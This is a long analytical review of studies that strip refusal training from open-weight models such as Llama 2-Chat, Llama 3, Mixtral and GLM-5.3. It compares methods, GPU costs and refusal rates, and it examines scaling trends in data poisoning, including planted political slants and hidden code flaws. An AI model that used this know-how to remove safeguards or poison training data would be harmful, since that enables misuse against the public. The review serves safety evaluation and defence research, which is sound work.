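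Missed refusals from the modified model would have been a more serious error because they would have made the attack look more successful than it was. For the second version, Lermen and colleagues therefore had a person read all 886 answers from the modified 70B model and added any refusals the program had missed. The number of refusals in the main categories rose from three in the first version to five in the second. They did this only for the modified model on RefusalBench, so the 95% refusal rate for the unmodified model still comes from phrase matching and may be slightly low.

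Phrase matching is therefore least reliable for a model that refuses often and in varied words. A list that misses a sixth of such a model's refusals can still give nearly the right refusal rate for a model that hardly ever refuses. These misses don't change the conclusion that refusals fell sharply, from 95% to 0.6%, but they would matter for a comparison between sizes. A 7B and a 70B model may phrase their refusals differently, so the same list could miss more of them at one size than at the other.

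### What the three sizes show

The paper's text gives exact counts only for the 70B model, and a bar chart shows the results for the smaller models. Lermen and colleagues report that at all three sizes, the unmodified models almost always refuse AdvBench prompts and the modified ones rarely do. They conclude that the method works at every size.

They also tested the models on AdvBench with a simple jailbreak, a change to the prompt that makes refusal less likely. Under the jailbreak, the unmodified models still refused 35–55% of the prompts, depending on size, while the modified 7B and 70B models refused none. The paper's first version had claimed zero refusals for all the modified models, so the narrower claim presumably means that the 13B model refused at least one prompt. Model size is unlikely to explain this, since both the smaller and larger models refused none, and a single refusal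 among 520 prompts could easily be due to chance.

These results are good evidence against a 70B model keeping a substantial share of its refusals where a 7B model loses them, but they are too imprecise to establish smaller differences. With 5 refusals in 520 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate is about 0.3% to 2.2%, even assuming the prompts are independent. A study would need about 2,300 independent prompts per model to reliably distinguish a true rate of 1% from one of 2%.

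A larger gap in the evidence is whether bigger models need more training to stop refusing. Lermen and colleagues measured refusals at the end of training, when hardly any were left at any size. If the 70B model had needed five times as many examples as the 7B model to reach that point, the final refusal rates would look the same. Finding such a difference would require training each size for the same number of steps and comparing refusal rates along the way. Similarly, the experiment shows that the adapter's rank was high enough for the 70B model, but not how low it could have been.

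It is also unknown how much the refusal rate varies by chance from one training run to another. The two overlapping teams made five modified Llama 2-Chat models, one for each combination of size and method they tried: 7B and 13B with full fine-tuning, and 7B, 13B and 70B with LoRA. Without repeated runs using different random seeds, nobody can tell whether a gap of one or two points between sizes is due to chance.

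### The 13B model with full fine-tuning

The other study came slightly earlier. *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023), a post of 12 October, announced a cheap way to undo the safety training of open models, and *BadLlama* followed with the full results for Llama 2-Chat 13B. Gade and colleagues updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, and also spent less than $200.

On AdvBench, their fully fine-tuned 13B model refused 11 of 520 prompts (2.11%), down from 99.03% before fine-tuning. The 70B model trained with LoRA refused 5 of the same 520. Both studies identified refusals by matching phrases, though possibly different ones, and the gap of six prompts could be due to chance. LoRA at 70B therefore did at least about as well as full fine-tuning at 13B, while training a far smaller share of the model's parameters.

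Both attacks fitted under the same low budget ceiling, even though training a 70B model with LoRA takes about 3.6 times as many operations per token as full fine-tuning of a 13B model. The saving from LoRA and quantization was in hardware, since full fine-tuning needs about two 80 GB GPUs even at 13B.

Gade and colleagues also gave the fine-tuned model several attempts at each AdvBench prompt. The share of prompts it refused every time fell to 0.38% with two attempts and to zero with three, while the unmodified model still refused 98.65% after three. The refusals that remain after fine-tuning therefore seem to result largely from random variation in how the model words its answer, whereas the unmodified model refuses consistently. A remaining refusal rate of 1% or 2% offers hardly any protection against a user who can ask again.

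The 13B study is stronger than the 70B study in that people judged the quality of the answers. Three contractors read the RefusalBench answers of the modified model, the original and a popular public "uncensored" model that others had trained from Llama 2 13B. They did not know which model had written each answer, and they disagreed in only 3% of cases about whether an answer was a refusal. By their count, the modified model followed about 99.5% of the instructions in most categories and 90% of those for hate speech, while the public model followed 60–80%.

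A single evaluator then rated each answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1), to catch what Gade and colleagues call deflection, where a model carries out a slightly different, safer instruction instead of refusing. The modified model's average ratings were between moderately and very helpful, and the original's were close to zero. One person's ratings on a three-point scale are a coarse measure, but they show that the evaluator found the modified model's answers useful and that the model was not just omitting its refusal phrases. On eight general benchmarks, the modified model did slightly worse than the original on most and slightly better on one.

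### Mixtral at 4 bits

In the second version of their paper, Lermen and colleagues added Mixtral Instruct, a mixture-of-experts model, and stored its frozen weights in 4 bits instead of 8. Fine-tuning also sharply reduced Mixtral's refusals.

This was the only 4-bit run, and the only one on a model from another developer. It shows that the method is not limited to dense models or to Meta's safety training. It is a weak test of quantization because the architecture, developer, original safety training and number of bits all changed at once. A direct test would train the same Llama 2-Chat model at 4, 8 and 16 bits and compare the refusals. Given this result, the attack on Llama 2-Chat 70B would probably also have worked at 4 bits, with half the memory and on a 48 GB GPU instead of an 80 GB one, but the paper does not report that experiment.

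### From missing refusals to misuse

Lermen and colleagues conclude that once a developer releases the weights, "safety training does not effectively prevent model misuse". Their measurements directly support part of this claim, showing that a person with the weights, one large GPU and some machine learning skill can make a 70B chat model answer nearly every harmful prompt in two test sets. Whether that person can then do more harm depends on how good the answers are and whether the same help was already available elsewhere, neither of which the experiment measured.

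There is little evidence on the quality of the 70B model's answers, because multiple-choice scores do not measure it. The paper includes some sample answers, and Lermen and colleagues report that, in their own use, the larger models gave more relevant and better reasoned answers. Their example is one instruction given to both the 7B and the 70B model. The 7B model's answer repeated itself, and the 70B model's was clearer. This fits the MMLU scores, but a single pair of answers chosen by the researchers is not a measurement. StrongREJECT and the *HarmBench* classifier, which could have scored hundreds of answers, did not exist until 2024.

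In the paper's test of a simple jailbreak, the unmodified models refused only 35–55% of AdvBench prompts, so an attacker could get them to comply with around half without any training. Fine-tuning raised this to nearly all. Other developers had also published uncensored models, most of them trained from the Llama 2 base model on instruction data without refusals. Lermen and colleagues found that these refused only slightly more often than their own models. In autumn 2023, removing the refusals from Llama 2-Chat therefore gave an attacker a more reliable and more pleasant tool than the alternatives, but similar tools were already available.

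The second version concedes that the scope for misusing current models is limited, and cites RAND Corporation and OpenAI studies of biological attacks. Its argument rests on future models with more dangerous abilities in fields such as hacking and biology. The experiment supports only the premise that refusal training can be removed cheaply. The argument also depends on whether future open models have such abilities and whether better safety training withstands fine-tuning, which an experiment on Llama 2 could not determine.

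Refusal training still has some effect on people who use the official model unmodified, perhaps because they lack the skill to change it or never try. This effect weakens once someone publishes an adapter or a modified model.

### What the researchers withheld

Lermen and colleagues saw a risk that someone might misuse their models, or repeat the experiment and misuse the result. To prevent misuse of their own models, they kept the weights private and secured. They considered the remaining danger low, partly because comparable uncensored models were already public. To make the experiment harder to repeat, they withheld the training data and the exact method. In the first version of the paper, they explained that the basic idea, the cost and the results were enough to make the point convincingly, and acknowledged that the paper might still inspire imitators. They offered RefusalBench to other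 researchers on request.

Without knowing the rank, the amount of data and the length of training, readers cannot check whether the three model sizes were treated equally or repeat the runs exactly. Confidence in the finding therefore has to come from other groups reaching the same result independently, as Qi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had already done for models up to 13B.

In the online discussion of the two studies, one commenter objected to publicizing a safety problem without offering a solution, and had kept similar results private for that reason. Lermen replied that someone first had to show clearly that LoRA can undo existing safety training. Gade, the first author of the 13B study, had planned to report only that the attack was possible, with a few sample answers, but added the cost because it strengthened the argument. Before starting, Gade had been fairly sure that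 the attack would work to some degree, but did not know what resources it would take. On this view, the cost is the main finding, because developers can use it to judge how many people could afford the attack.

### Objections to the argument

Another commenter asked whether fine-tuning gives an attacker much that a clever pretext does not, since someone who wants malicious code can often get it from a commercial chatbot by disguising the purpose. Lermen replied that requests with an obvious purpose are difficult to disguise, and that more capable models may detect the disguise. The team had also tried five automatically generated jailbreaks on two models in a small preliminary test. The jailbreaks often failed, and some changed the meaning of the request, so the model answered a different question.

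In a third objection, the commenter argued that showing people can modify the model refutes nothing if Meta never meant its safety training to prevent that. Gade answered that safety had clearly mattered to the decision to release, since Meta had held back the 34B model for failing its safety standards. The Llama 2 paper gives a slightly different reason, which is that Touvron and colleagues had not had enough time to test that model for failures. Either way, Meta treated testing as a condition of release, and the tests it describes cover the model as published. The objection is fair to Meta's engineers, who may have done what they set out to do, but it does not help someone who relies on those tests to judge how people will use the model after changing it.

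An attacker could also skip the chat model and train the base model, which Meta released at the same time and which has no refusals to remove. Gade granted that this was unsurprising, but found models trained this way less helpful and less pleasant to talk to than a chat model with its refusals removed. The human ratings in the 13B study support this, although they compare only one model of each kind. Gade expected the practical harm from models of that generation to be large-scale phishing and propaganda, for which a fluent and cooperative chat model is useful.

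Other commenters worried that if developers stop releasing weights, safety research that needs them will be left to a few private companies. One also thought a ban would be pointless because people can share the files among themselves. For the same reason, a developer cannot take back a release it regrets.

### Advice to developers

In the first version of their paper, Lermen and colleagues urged Meta to reconsider its policy of releasing powerful models, because they judged the overall effect of future releases to be negative. In the second version, they made a milder request, asking developers to weigh benefits against risks and to make fine-tuning a core part of that assessment. Gade and colleagues add that the assessment should go beyond refusals. They had not trained their model to be good at deception or harassment, and they expected that an attacker who did could make it considerably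 better at both.

Neither team knew of a defence that would make open release safe. Lermen and colleagues discuss several proposals, such as building models that resist being adapted to harmful tasks and removing dangerous material from the pretraining data. Filtering has a drawback, because the same knowledge of biology or computer security also has harmless uses. They also suggest the more modest goal of guaranteeing that a model's refusals will survive LoRA up to a certain rank. An attacker could still raise the rank, but the attack would be measurably more demanding, and developers would have a number to report.

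Gade proposed that developers use the attack on their own models before release, removing the refusals to test what a model can do. If the model still cannot answer a dangerous question, it probably lacks the knowledge, perhaps because the developer filtered the pretraining data. If it can answer, refusal training had only hidden the ability, and anyone who downloads the weights can recover it.

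## Llama 3 at 8B and 70B: time and cost (2024)

Lermen and colleagues kept their 70B run under $200 but did not publish a cost for each model size. In *Badllama 3* (July 2024), Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, removed the refusals from the 8B and 70B chat versions of Llama 3 and reported the time and cost for each. Meta had released the models that April.

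The main method was QLoRA with 4-bit weights. Volkov also tested two newer methods. Representation fine-tuning trains a small correction to the model's intermediate results without changing the weights. Direct weight editing suppresses refusals by calculating a change to the weights, without any training.

### Five minutes and 45 minutes

Standard fine-tuning on a single data-centre GPU took 5 minutes for the 8B model and 45 minutes for the 70B model. The larger model has 8.75 times as many parameters and took nine times as long, as expected from the operation count for LoRA. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would process just under a million tokens in each of these runs.

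The close match is partly luck, because the times are round numbers. If Volkov rounded to the nearest five minutes, the 8B run took between 2.5 and 7.5 minutes and the 70B run between 42.5 and 47.5, so the true ratio could be from 6 to 19. Volkov also had two private training datasets, one more than three times as large as the other, and does not state which one each run used. The ratio measures the effect of model size only if both models trained on the same amount of data.

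The paper's abstract gives shorter times, one minute for 8B and 30 minutes for 70B, a ratio of 30. These presumably come from the newer methods, which Volkov found to be three to five times faster. That would explain the drop from five minutes to one, but not the proportionally smaller drop from 45 minutes to 30. Volkov planned to chart the time and number of operations for every method in a later version. Until someone publishes such measurements, the main evidence for proportional growth is the arithmetic, which the 5 and 45 minutes roughly confirm.

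### Why the prices give no ratio

Volkov puts the cost at less than $0.50 for the 8B model and less than $2.50 for the 70B model. Both figures are upper limits. The first holds for any GPU price up to $6 an hour, and the second only for prices up to $3.33. At the same hourly price, the 70B run costs about nine times as much as the 8B run, because it takes that much longer, so the difference in cost is larger than the fivefold difference between the limits. At $2 an hour, for example, the 8B run costs $0.17 and the 70B run $1.50.

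Volkov removed the 8B model's refusals in 30 minutes, at no cost, on an older GPU that a cloud service lends for free. The GPU has 16 GB of memory. *FinLoRA* measured roughly 8 GB for fine-tuning Llama 3 8B at 4 bits, which fits, and 43 GB for the 70B model, which does not. The difference in memory therefore matters more than the difference in time for someone with no budget, but neither is much of an obstacle for anyone who can spend a few dollars.

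### HarmBench results at both sizes

Volkov used *HarmBench* to measure compliance. The table shows attack success rates before and after QLoRA. Volkov gives only percentages. The category sizes and the combined row come from the whole numbers of prompts that match those percentages.

| Category (number of prompts) | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological (56) | 3.6% | 96.4% | 7.1% | 96.4% |
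| Cybercrime (67) | 17.9% | 86.6% | 38.8% | 100% |
| Harassment (25) | 0% | 96.0% | 8.0% | 100% |
| Other illegal activities (65) | 3.1% | 95.4% | 6.2% | 96.9% |
| Misinformation (65) | 23.1% | 96.9% | 40.0% | 93.8% |
| General harm (22) | 13.6% | 86.4% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| These six combined (300) | 11.3% | 93.3% | 21.3% | 96.7% |
| Copyright (100) | 27.0% | 17.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% |

The unmodified 70B model refused less often than the 8B model in five of the six main categories. It already complied with 26 of the 67 cybercrime prompts, against 12 for the 8B model. QLoRA therefore raised the combined success rate by 75 percentage points at 70B, compared with 82 at 8B, although the 70B model ended up slightly more compliant. The smaller increase is not evidence that the 70B model was more resistant to the attack.

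A fairer measure is the share of each model's original resistance that QLoRA removed, which was 92% at 8B and 96% at 70B. The 8B model failed to comply with 266 of the 300 prompts before training and 20 after. For the 70B model, the number fell from 236 to 10.

That small difference is weak evidence that large models lose their refusals more completely. Nine of the ten extra successes at 70B are in cybercrime, and the other two methods do not show the same pattern. With representation fine-tuning, the combined success rate was 93.7% at 8B and 86.7% at 70B. With direct weight editing, it was 94.0% at both sizes, using modified models that Volkov obtained from the method's developers. If size itself had a strong effect, it should appear in the same direction under all three methods. The variation more likely comes from the details of each method and from chance, and Volkov gives only one result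 for each combination of size and method.

Copyright is the only category in which QLoRA did not increase the success rate, probably because *HarmBench* requires the protected text itself, which a model that complies may not have memorized. For the 8B model, the rate fell from 27% to 17%.

Volkov did not measure how useful the answers in the other categories were, but judged them "reasonably good to the naked eye". He planned to compare their quality systematically in the next version.

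### Capability loss

Volkov describes the loss of general capability as minimal. The evidence is six short tests, each using about a hundred questions to estimate a model's score on a longer benchmark. Besides HellaSwag and MMLU, they cover school science (ARC), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday reasoning (WinoGrande) and multi-step math word problems (GSM8K).

| Short test | 8B before | 8B after QLoRA | 70B before | 70B after QLoRA |
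|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 62.6 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag | 82.2 | 80.7 | 84.8 | 85.4 |
| MMLU | 58.0 | 57.5 | 72.3 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 50.1 | 47.5 | 59.9 | 59.4 |
| WinoGrande | 68.2 | 72.7 | 77.5 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.0 | 67.6 | 91.6 | 87.0 |
| Average | 66.2 | 64.6 | 76.6 | 75.9 |

The average scores support Volkov's description, falling 1.5 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, but the GSM8K scores do not, falling 8.3 points at 8B and 4.6 at 70B. With so few questions, a shift of a few points can be chance, as the 8B model's 4.5-point gain on WinoGrande probably is. But GSM8K is the only one of the six benchmarks in which the model has to write out a solution, so it is the closest to the long, connected answers an attacker would want.

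The 70B model's share of wrong answers rose from 8.4% to 13.0%, or by about half, while the 8B model's rose from 24.1% to 32.4%, or by about a third. The smaller absolute drop in accuracy at 70B therefore does not show that larger models withstand the training better, because the 70B model made fewer mistakes to begin with.

Removing refusals does not have to reduce mathematical skill. The 70B model with directly edited weights scored 92.5 on GSM8K, slightly above the original, whereas representation fine-tuning lowered the score to 83.8. The drop at 70B therefore probably comes from training on new examples, which can change how a model writes out its reasoning, rather than from removing refusals. At 8B, all three methods lowered the score, but direct editing lowered it the least.

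### From hundreds of hours to minutes

According to Volkov, better algorithms cut the GPU time for removing safety training from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. An appendix explains where these figures come from, which are less comparable than they appear.

The figure for 2022 is an extrapolation from a model of March 2023. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for three hours on eight GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. Volkov scaled this up to the largest LLaMA model in proportion to size:

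(65 / 7) × 24 ≈ 223 GPU-hours.

The task also differed. LLaMA 7B was a base model with no refusals to remove, and Taori and colleagues used 52,000 examples to teach it to follow instructions. Volkov's two datasets contain roughly a tenth and a third as many. The 223 hours are therefore an estimate of the time needed to turn a large base model into an assistant, assuming no one looked for a more efficient method.

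Volkov chose LLaMA 65B for the comparison because it is about as capable as Llama 3 8B. Both score about 68% on MMLU, so an attacker who wanted that level of ability could switch to a model an eighth of the size. That saving comes from Meta's progress in pretraining, not from better ways of removing refusals, and comparing models of similar size separates the two.

| Comparison | Earlier GPU time | Llama 3 GPU time | Reduction |
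|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability: LLaMA 65B and Llama 3 8B | 223 hours (extrapolated) | 5 minutes | 2,700× |
| Similar size: LLaMA 7B and Llama 3 8B | 24 hours | 5 minutes | 290× |
| Similar size: LLaMA 65B and Llama 3 70B | 223 hours (extrapolated) | 45 minutes | 300× |

The reduction is about 300-fold between models of similar size, partly because the datasets were smaller. The headline comparison includes a further factor of nine from using a smaller model. Which comparison is more useful depends on the level of skill needed. Someone who needs only a fixed level, for instance to write convincing phishing messages, benefits from both the reduction at a given size and the ability of smaller models to match older, larger ones. The second kind of progress doesn't help someone who wants the strongest open model available, because they have to pay for whatever size that model is.

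The middle figure, tens of hours in 2023, comes from private communication with the team that modified Llama 2-Chat 13B. That model also fails the equal-capability requirement, since its base version scored 54.8% on MMLU. Volkov lists the run as low-rank training on 8-bit weights, while Gade and colleagues describe it as full fine-tuning.

The Mixtral run that Lermen and colleagues added to their paper in 2024 is a better clue to the cause of the decline. Volkov puts that run at tens of minutes. Mixtral activates 13 billion parameters per token, as many as Llama 2 13B has, so the two need similar computation per token in low-rank training. The drop from tens of hours to tens of minutes must then come mostly from faster software and less training. Volkov says a better method of computing attention made training eight times faster. The later study's dataset is also less than a third the size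 of the 13B study's. If each team used its own data, the two changes together give a factor of almost 30, which would account for much of the decline.

None of these savings obviously depends on model size. Faster attention and smaller datasets reduce the time at both 8B and 70B, and the ratio between the two times stays roughly the same.

### Costs that do not grow with the model

The $2.50 covers GPU time for one successful run. The whole cost of an attack is closer to

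total cost = fixed costs + (price per GPU-hour × GPU-hours),

where only the second part grows in proportion to model size. The largest fixed cost is usually the training data, because the same examples serve for a model of any size. In Alpaca's case, the data cost up to $500 and the training up to $100. Volkov paid nothing for new data, since both datasets were left over from the two Llama 2 studies. The $200 budget of Lermen and colleagues included generating theirs. Setting $200 beside $2.50 therefore exaggerates how much cheaper the attack became within a year.

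Fixed costs also reduce the effect of model size on the total cost. If the data cost $100 and a GPU-hour cost $2, the total would be $100.17 for the 8B model and $101.50 for the 70B model, so a ninefold increase in computing time would raise the total by just over 1%.

Other costs depend only partly on model size. At these prices, a researcher who needs twenty runs to find settings that work pays about $3 at 8B and $30 at 70B. When testing the result, a person spends the same time writing prompts and reading answers at any size, but generating the answers takes more computation on a larger model. For models of up to 70B, all of this is cheap compared with a skilled person's time.

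### Two costs from 2026

Volkov expected that the cost could fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025. Published costs for two of the large open models of 2026 are much higher than $2.50, but those models are far larger and the figures seem to cover more of the work.

Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters and activates 32 billion of them for each token, according to its model card, *Kimi K2.5*. In an independent safety evaluation by researchers from several universities and institutes, one tester reduced the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its main capabilities intact. This took less than $500 of computing and about ten hours of work. LoRA on a model with 32 billion active parameters takes less than half as many operations per token as on Llama 3 70B, so the number of operations can't explain why the computing cost more than for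 Llama. Memory is a likelier reason, because the weights fill at least seven 80 GB GPUs even at 4 bits. Trial runs may also have added to the cost. At $50 an hour, the tester's time would have added about $500.

The second figure comes from a test of GLM-5.3, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In a study for the AI company Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique. One technique was to edit the weights directly. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that this took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, and lowered the refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss on science questions. Anthropic estimates that a team that had done it before would need closer to 600 GPU-hours,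 or $1,200.

The difference between the two estimates suggests that nearly three-quarters of the computing time went into working out the method. In 2024 Volkov described direct editing as the cheapest of the three methods because it needs no training and uses computation only to find a good edit. On a very large model, that search can evidently become the main expense. The 2,200 hours are therefore of little use for estimating how the cost of a single QLoRA run grows with model size, and neither 2026 figure can confirm or refute Volkov's forecast.

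Most people who use a modified model pay none of these costs. Volkov's adapters take up less than 100 MB, small enough to share easily. Someone published a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals 20 days after the model's release. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days.

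## Twenty-four models from 1.5B to 72B trained the same way

The studies of Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3 measured refusals only at the end of training, so they could not show whether model size affects how quickly refusals disappear. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect by giving 24 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same training and testing them after every pass over the data. Most of the team belonged to FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. An extended version, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), reports the same results in more detail but gives the number of models as 23.

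### A few harmful examples among thousands

Data poisoning means corrupting part of the data that a model trains on. In the experiment on refusals, the imagined attacker is a customer who fine-tunes a model through an API and hides a few harmful examples among harmless ones to get past the provider's screening. Someone who has the weights doesn't face that screening and can train on harmful examples alone. Diluted data is still useful for comparing model sizes, because it can leave models refusing some requests but not others, which makes differences between them visible.

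The models came from eight series: Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Each training set had 5,000 examples. Harmful requests with compliant answers made up 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% of each set, or at most 100 examples, and the rest were ordinary passages from books. Every model trained for five epochs (passes over the data) using QLoRA on 4-bit weights with the same default settings.

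After each epoch the model answered 50 harmful prompts. The outcome is the change in its StrongREJECT score:

learned score = score after the epoch − score before training.

A model whose score rises from 0.05 to 0.45 has a learned score of 0.40. If the starting score were not subtracted, a model that refused less to begin with would seem to have learned more. Llama 3 70B, for example, started out refusing less than the 8B version.

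Fine-tuning used between 15 and 160 GB of memory, depending on the model. The largest model has 48 times as many parameters as the smallest but needed only about eleven times as much memory. The 160 GB is far above the 43 GB that *FinLoRA* measured for Llama 3 70B, so the team evidently did not try to minimize memory use. The runs took three to nine hours on up to four GPUs. Because the number of GPUs varied, these times do not show how the amount of computation grows with model size.

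### Comparing models within a family

Comparing large and small models from different developers can mislead, because developers train refusals differently. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives StrongREJECT scores for three models fine-tuned only on harmless data: 0.300 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5 14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5 32B. The smallest model looks the most fragile, but it is also the only one from Meta. Of the two Qwen models, the larger scored slightly higher.

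Bowen and colleagues dealt with this problem through a regression with fixed effects. In plain form, the equation is

learned score = α_s + γ_p + β log N,

where N is the number of parameters, α_s is a separate constant for each series and γ_p is one for each share of harmful data. Suppose every Llama model learned 0.2 more than a Qwen model of the same size. The series constants would absorb that gap, and β would depend only on whether larger Llama models learned more than smaller Llama models, and likewise within Qwen and the other series. A positive β means that larger models learned more harmful behaviour from the same data.

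Fixed effects cannot remove differences within a series, such as differences in how Meta trained the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat. These differences should matter less across eight series than in a study of one, unless several developers make the same changes for their largest models.

### How large the trend is

| Epoch | β | Standard error | p-value | Predicted difference, 7B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
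| 1 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.061 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.15 |

The last column depends on the base of the logarithm, which Bowen and colleagues do not name. On their chart of the results, the size axis has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each is about 2.72 times the one before, which points to the natural logarithm. The predicted difference after five epochs is then

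0.063 × ln(70/7) = 0.063 × 2.303 ≈ 0.145.

If the logarithm were base 10, the difference would be 0.063. With the natural logarithm, the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24.

On 50 prompts, a difference of 0.145 is equivalent to about seven more top-graded answers in place of refusals, which is a moderate effect. The learned scores of the 24 models ranged from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so a tenfold difference in size accounts for about a quarter of the range. Knowing only that one model is larger than another from a different developer would not be enough to predict which one learns more.

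The p-value is the probability of finding a coefficient at least this far from zero if size had no effect. Each model appears in the regression several times, once for each share of harmful data, and its results resemble one another. The standard errors allow for this by grouping related results into clusters, which are models according to the paper's text but series according to its table. The published p-values are probably too small because they match a normal distribution, which is too optimistic when there are few clusters. With eight clusters, the more cautious t distribution gives about 0.07 for the first epoch and 0.02 for each of the others. The trend is doubtful after one epoch and fairly well supported from the second.

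In an exploratory analysis, Bowen and colleagues checked whether the trend weakens when the data contains fewer harmful examples. It did after the first epoch, but they found no sign of weakening from the second epoch onwards. The smallest nonzero harmful share they tested was 0.5%, or 25 examples.

These results are compatible with those for Llama 2-Chat and Llama 3, which ended up almost fully compliant at every size. A few harmful examples may change a large model more than a small one, while several thousand change both almost completely. If so, size matters little to an attacker who has the weights and can easily add more examples, but it matters more to a provider whose screening lets a few harmful examples through.

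### Willingness and quality in one score

Part of the trend may have nothing to do with refusals, because the StrongREJECT score also rises with the quality of an answer. Suppose a 7B and a 70B model both refuse everything before training, and both answer 60% of the prompts afterwards. If the smaller model's answers earn 0.65 for quality and the larger one's earn 0.90, the learned scores are

0.60 × 0.65 = 0.39 and 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

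The difference of 0.15 is as large as the one the regression predicts, although both models lost the same share of their refusals.

Bowen and colleagues chose a combined score because misuse requires a model that is both willing and capable. The score is a reasonable measure of danger, but the regression does not show whether training removes more refusals from a larger model. Rerunning the regression with the refusal rate as the outcome would show this, and would need no new training if the team kept the graded answers.

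### The Gemma 2 exception

Bowen and colleagues also estimated a separate slope for each series. Gemma 2, which Google released in 2B, 9B and 27B sizes, stood out because its larger models learned less harmful behaviour than its smaller ones.

The team had no reason beforehand to expect this of Gemma 2, and picked it out because its slope was the lowest of the eight. The lowest of several noisy estimates is usually too low, since bad luck is part of what put it at the bottom. To correct for this, they treated the true slopes of the eight series as draws from a common bell curve and pulled each estimate towards the centre of that curve. If the errors of the different series are independent, the corrected slope is

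(τ²b + s²μ) / (τ² + s²),

where b is the original estimate, s² is the variance of its error, and μ and τ² are the mean and variance of the common curve. The noisier the estimate, the closer it moves to μ.

After this correction, Gemma 2's slope was still negative at every epoch, from −0.020 after the first to −0.063 after the fifth. The estimated probability that the true slope is negative was 96% after the fifth epoch and never fell below 91%. With a slope of −0.063, the 27B model's learned score would be about 0.16 lower than the 2B model's. A second, non-Bayesian correction put the final slope at −0.122, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.207 to −0.035, but its intervals for the first two epochs included zero. Gemma 2 is probably a real exception, but the size of its slope is uncertain.

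One possible cause is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Bowen and colleagues suggest this only in the extended version and do not explain how it would reverse the trend. Meta also used a form of imitation when it trained the smaller versions of Llama 2-Chat on answers from the 70B model, yet Bowen's team singled out only the Gemma 2 series as an exception. This is weak evidence against distillation as a general explanation, but distillation methods differ, and some may affect refusals more than others.

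The other possibility is that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning and the larger ones are ordinary. The 2B model did learn more harmful behaviour than other models of about its size, and in a series of three, one outlier at the end can determine the slope. If so, developers can learn from Gemma 2 that small models may be fragile, but not how to protect large ones. The two causes could also be connected, if distillation made the 2B model fragile.

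The trend for refusals is statistically significant with or without Gemma 2. The estimate from all eight series is safer to use, because dropping a series after seeing that it goes against the trend will make the trend look stronger.

### Faster learning or weaker refusals

Bowen and colleagues propose two explanations for the main trend. Larger models may need fewer examples whatever they are learning, a property called sample efficiency that earlier research had found in pretraining. Alternatively, refusal training may be easier to remove from larger models. In that case, developers could look for a better way to train large models to refuse. Sample efficiency would be harder to address because it is also one of the reasons large models are useful.

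To separate the two, the team suggests testing whether size has a stronger effect on learning harmful behaviour than on learning harmless behaviour. A researcher could train the same models to end every answer with a proverb, say, using equally few examples in equally diluted data. With the results of both experiments in one regression, the part that concerns size would be

β log N + δ (harmful × log N),

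where "harmful" is 1 for the runs on harmful data and 0 for the others. β then measures how much faster larger models learn in general, and δ measures any further effect of size on the loss of refusals. A δ close to zero would favour sample efficiency. Both outcomes would have to measure only whether the model shows the new behaviour, because otherwise the better answers of larger models could inflate δ.

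Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the nearest experiment in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They trained Qwen models of 0.5B, 4B and 7B to write positive film reviews and then negative ones, and in a separate task to give safe answers and then unsafe ones. In both tasks, the larger models lost the first behaviour faster at the start and more slowly later. Since this happened with film reviews too, it is unlikely to be specific to refusals.

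However, both tasks reverse something the model had just learned in fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues explain the result by saying that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, which involves far more data than any later stage. If so, large models could lose all kinds of fine-tuned behaviour more easily without learning new behaviours faster. The proverb test would distinguish these possibilities because it adds a habit rather than undoing one. The experiment also included no model larger than 7B, which is the small end of the comparison with a 70B model.

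Bowen and colleagues also taught the same models to show a political slant and to put a hidden flaw in computer code, neither of which depends mainly on overcoming refusals. The coefficients after five epochs were again positive, at 0.040 for the slant and 0.024 for the flaw, though the second could be chance (p = 0.129). This is indirect evidence for sample efficiency, but the scores use different scales from the one for refusals, so the coefficients cannot show whether refusals are a special case.

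Earlier results were mixed. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, they used 100 poisoned examples to train the models to label negative texts as positive whenever a certain name appeared. The 770M model mislabelled about 40% of the test texts, and the two larger models mislabelled nearly all of them. The larger models also needed fewer passes over the data to reach the same error rate, which the team connected with sample efficiency.

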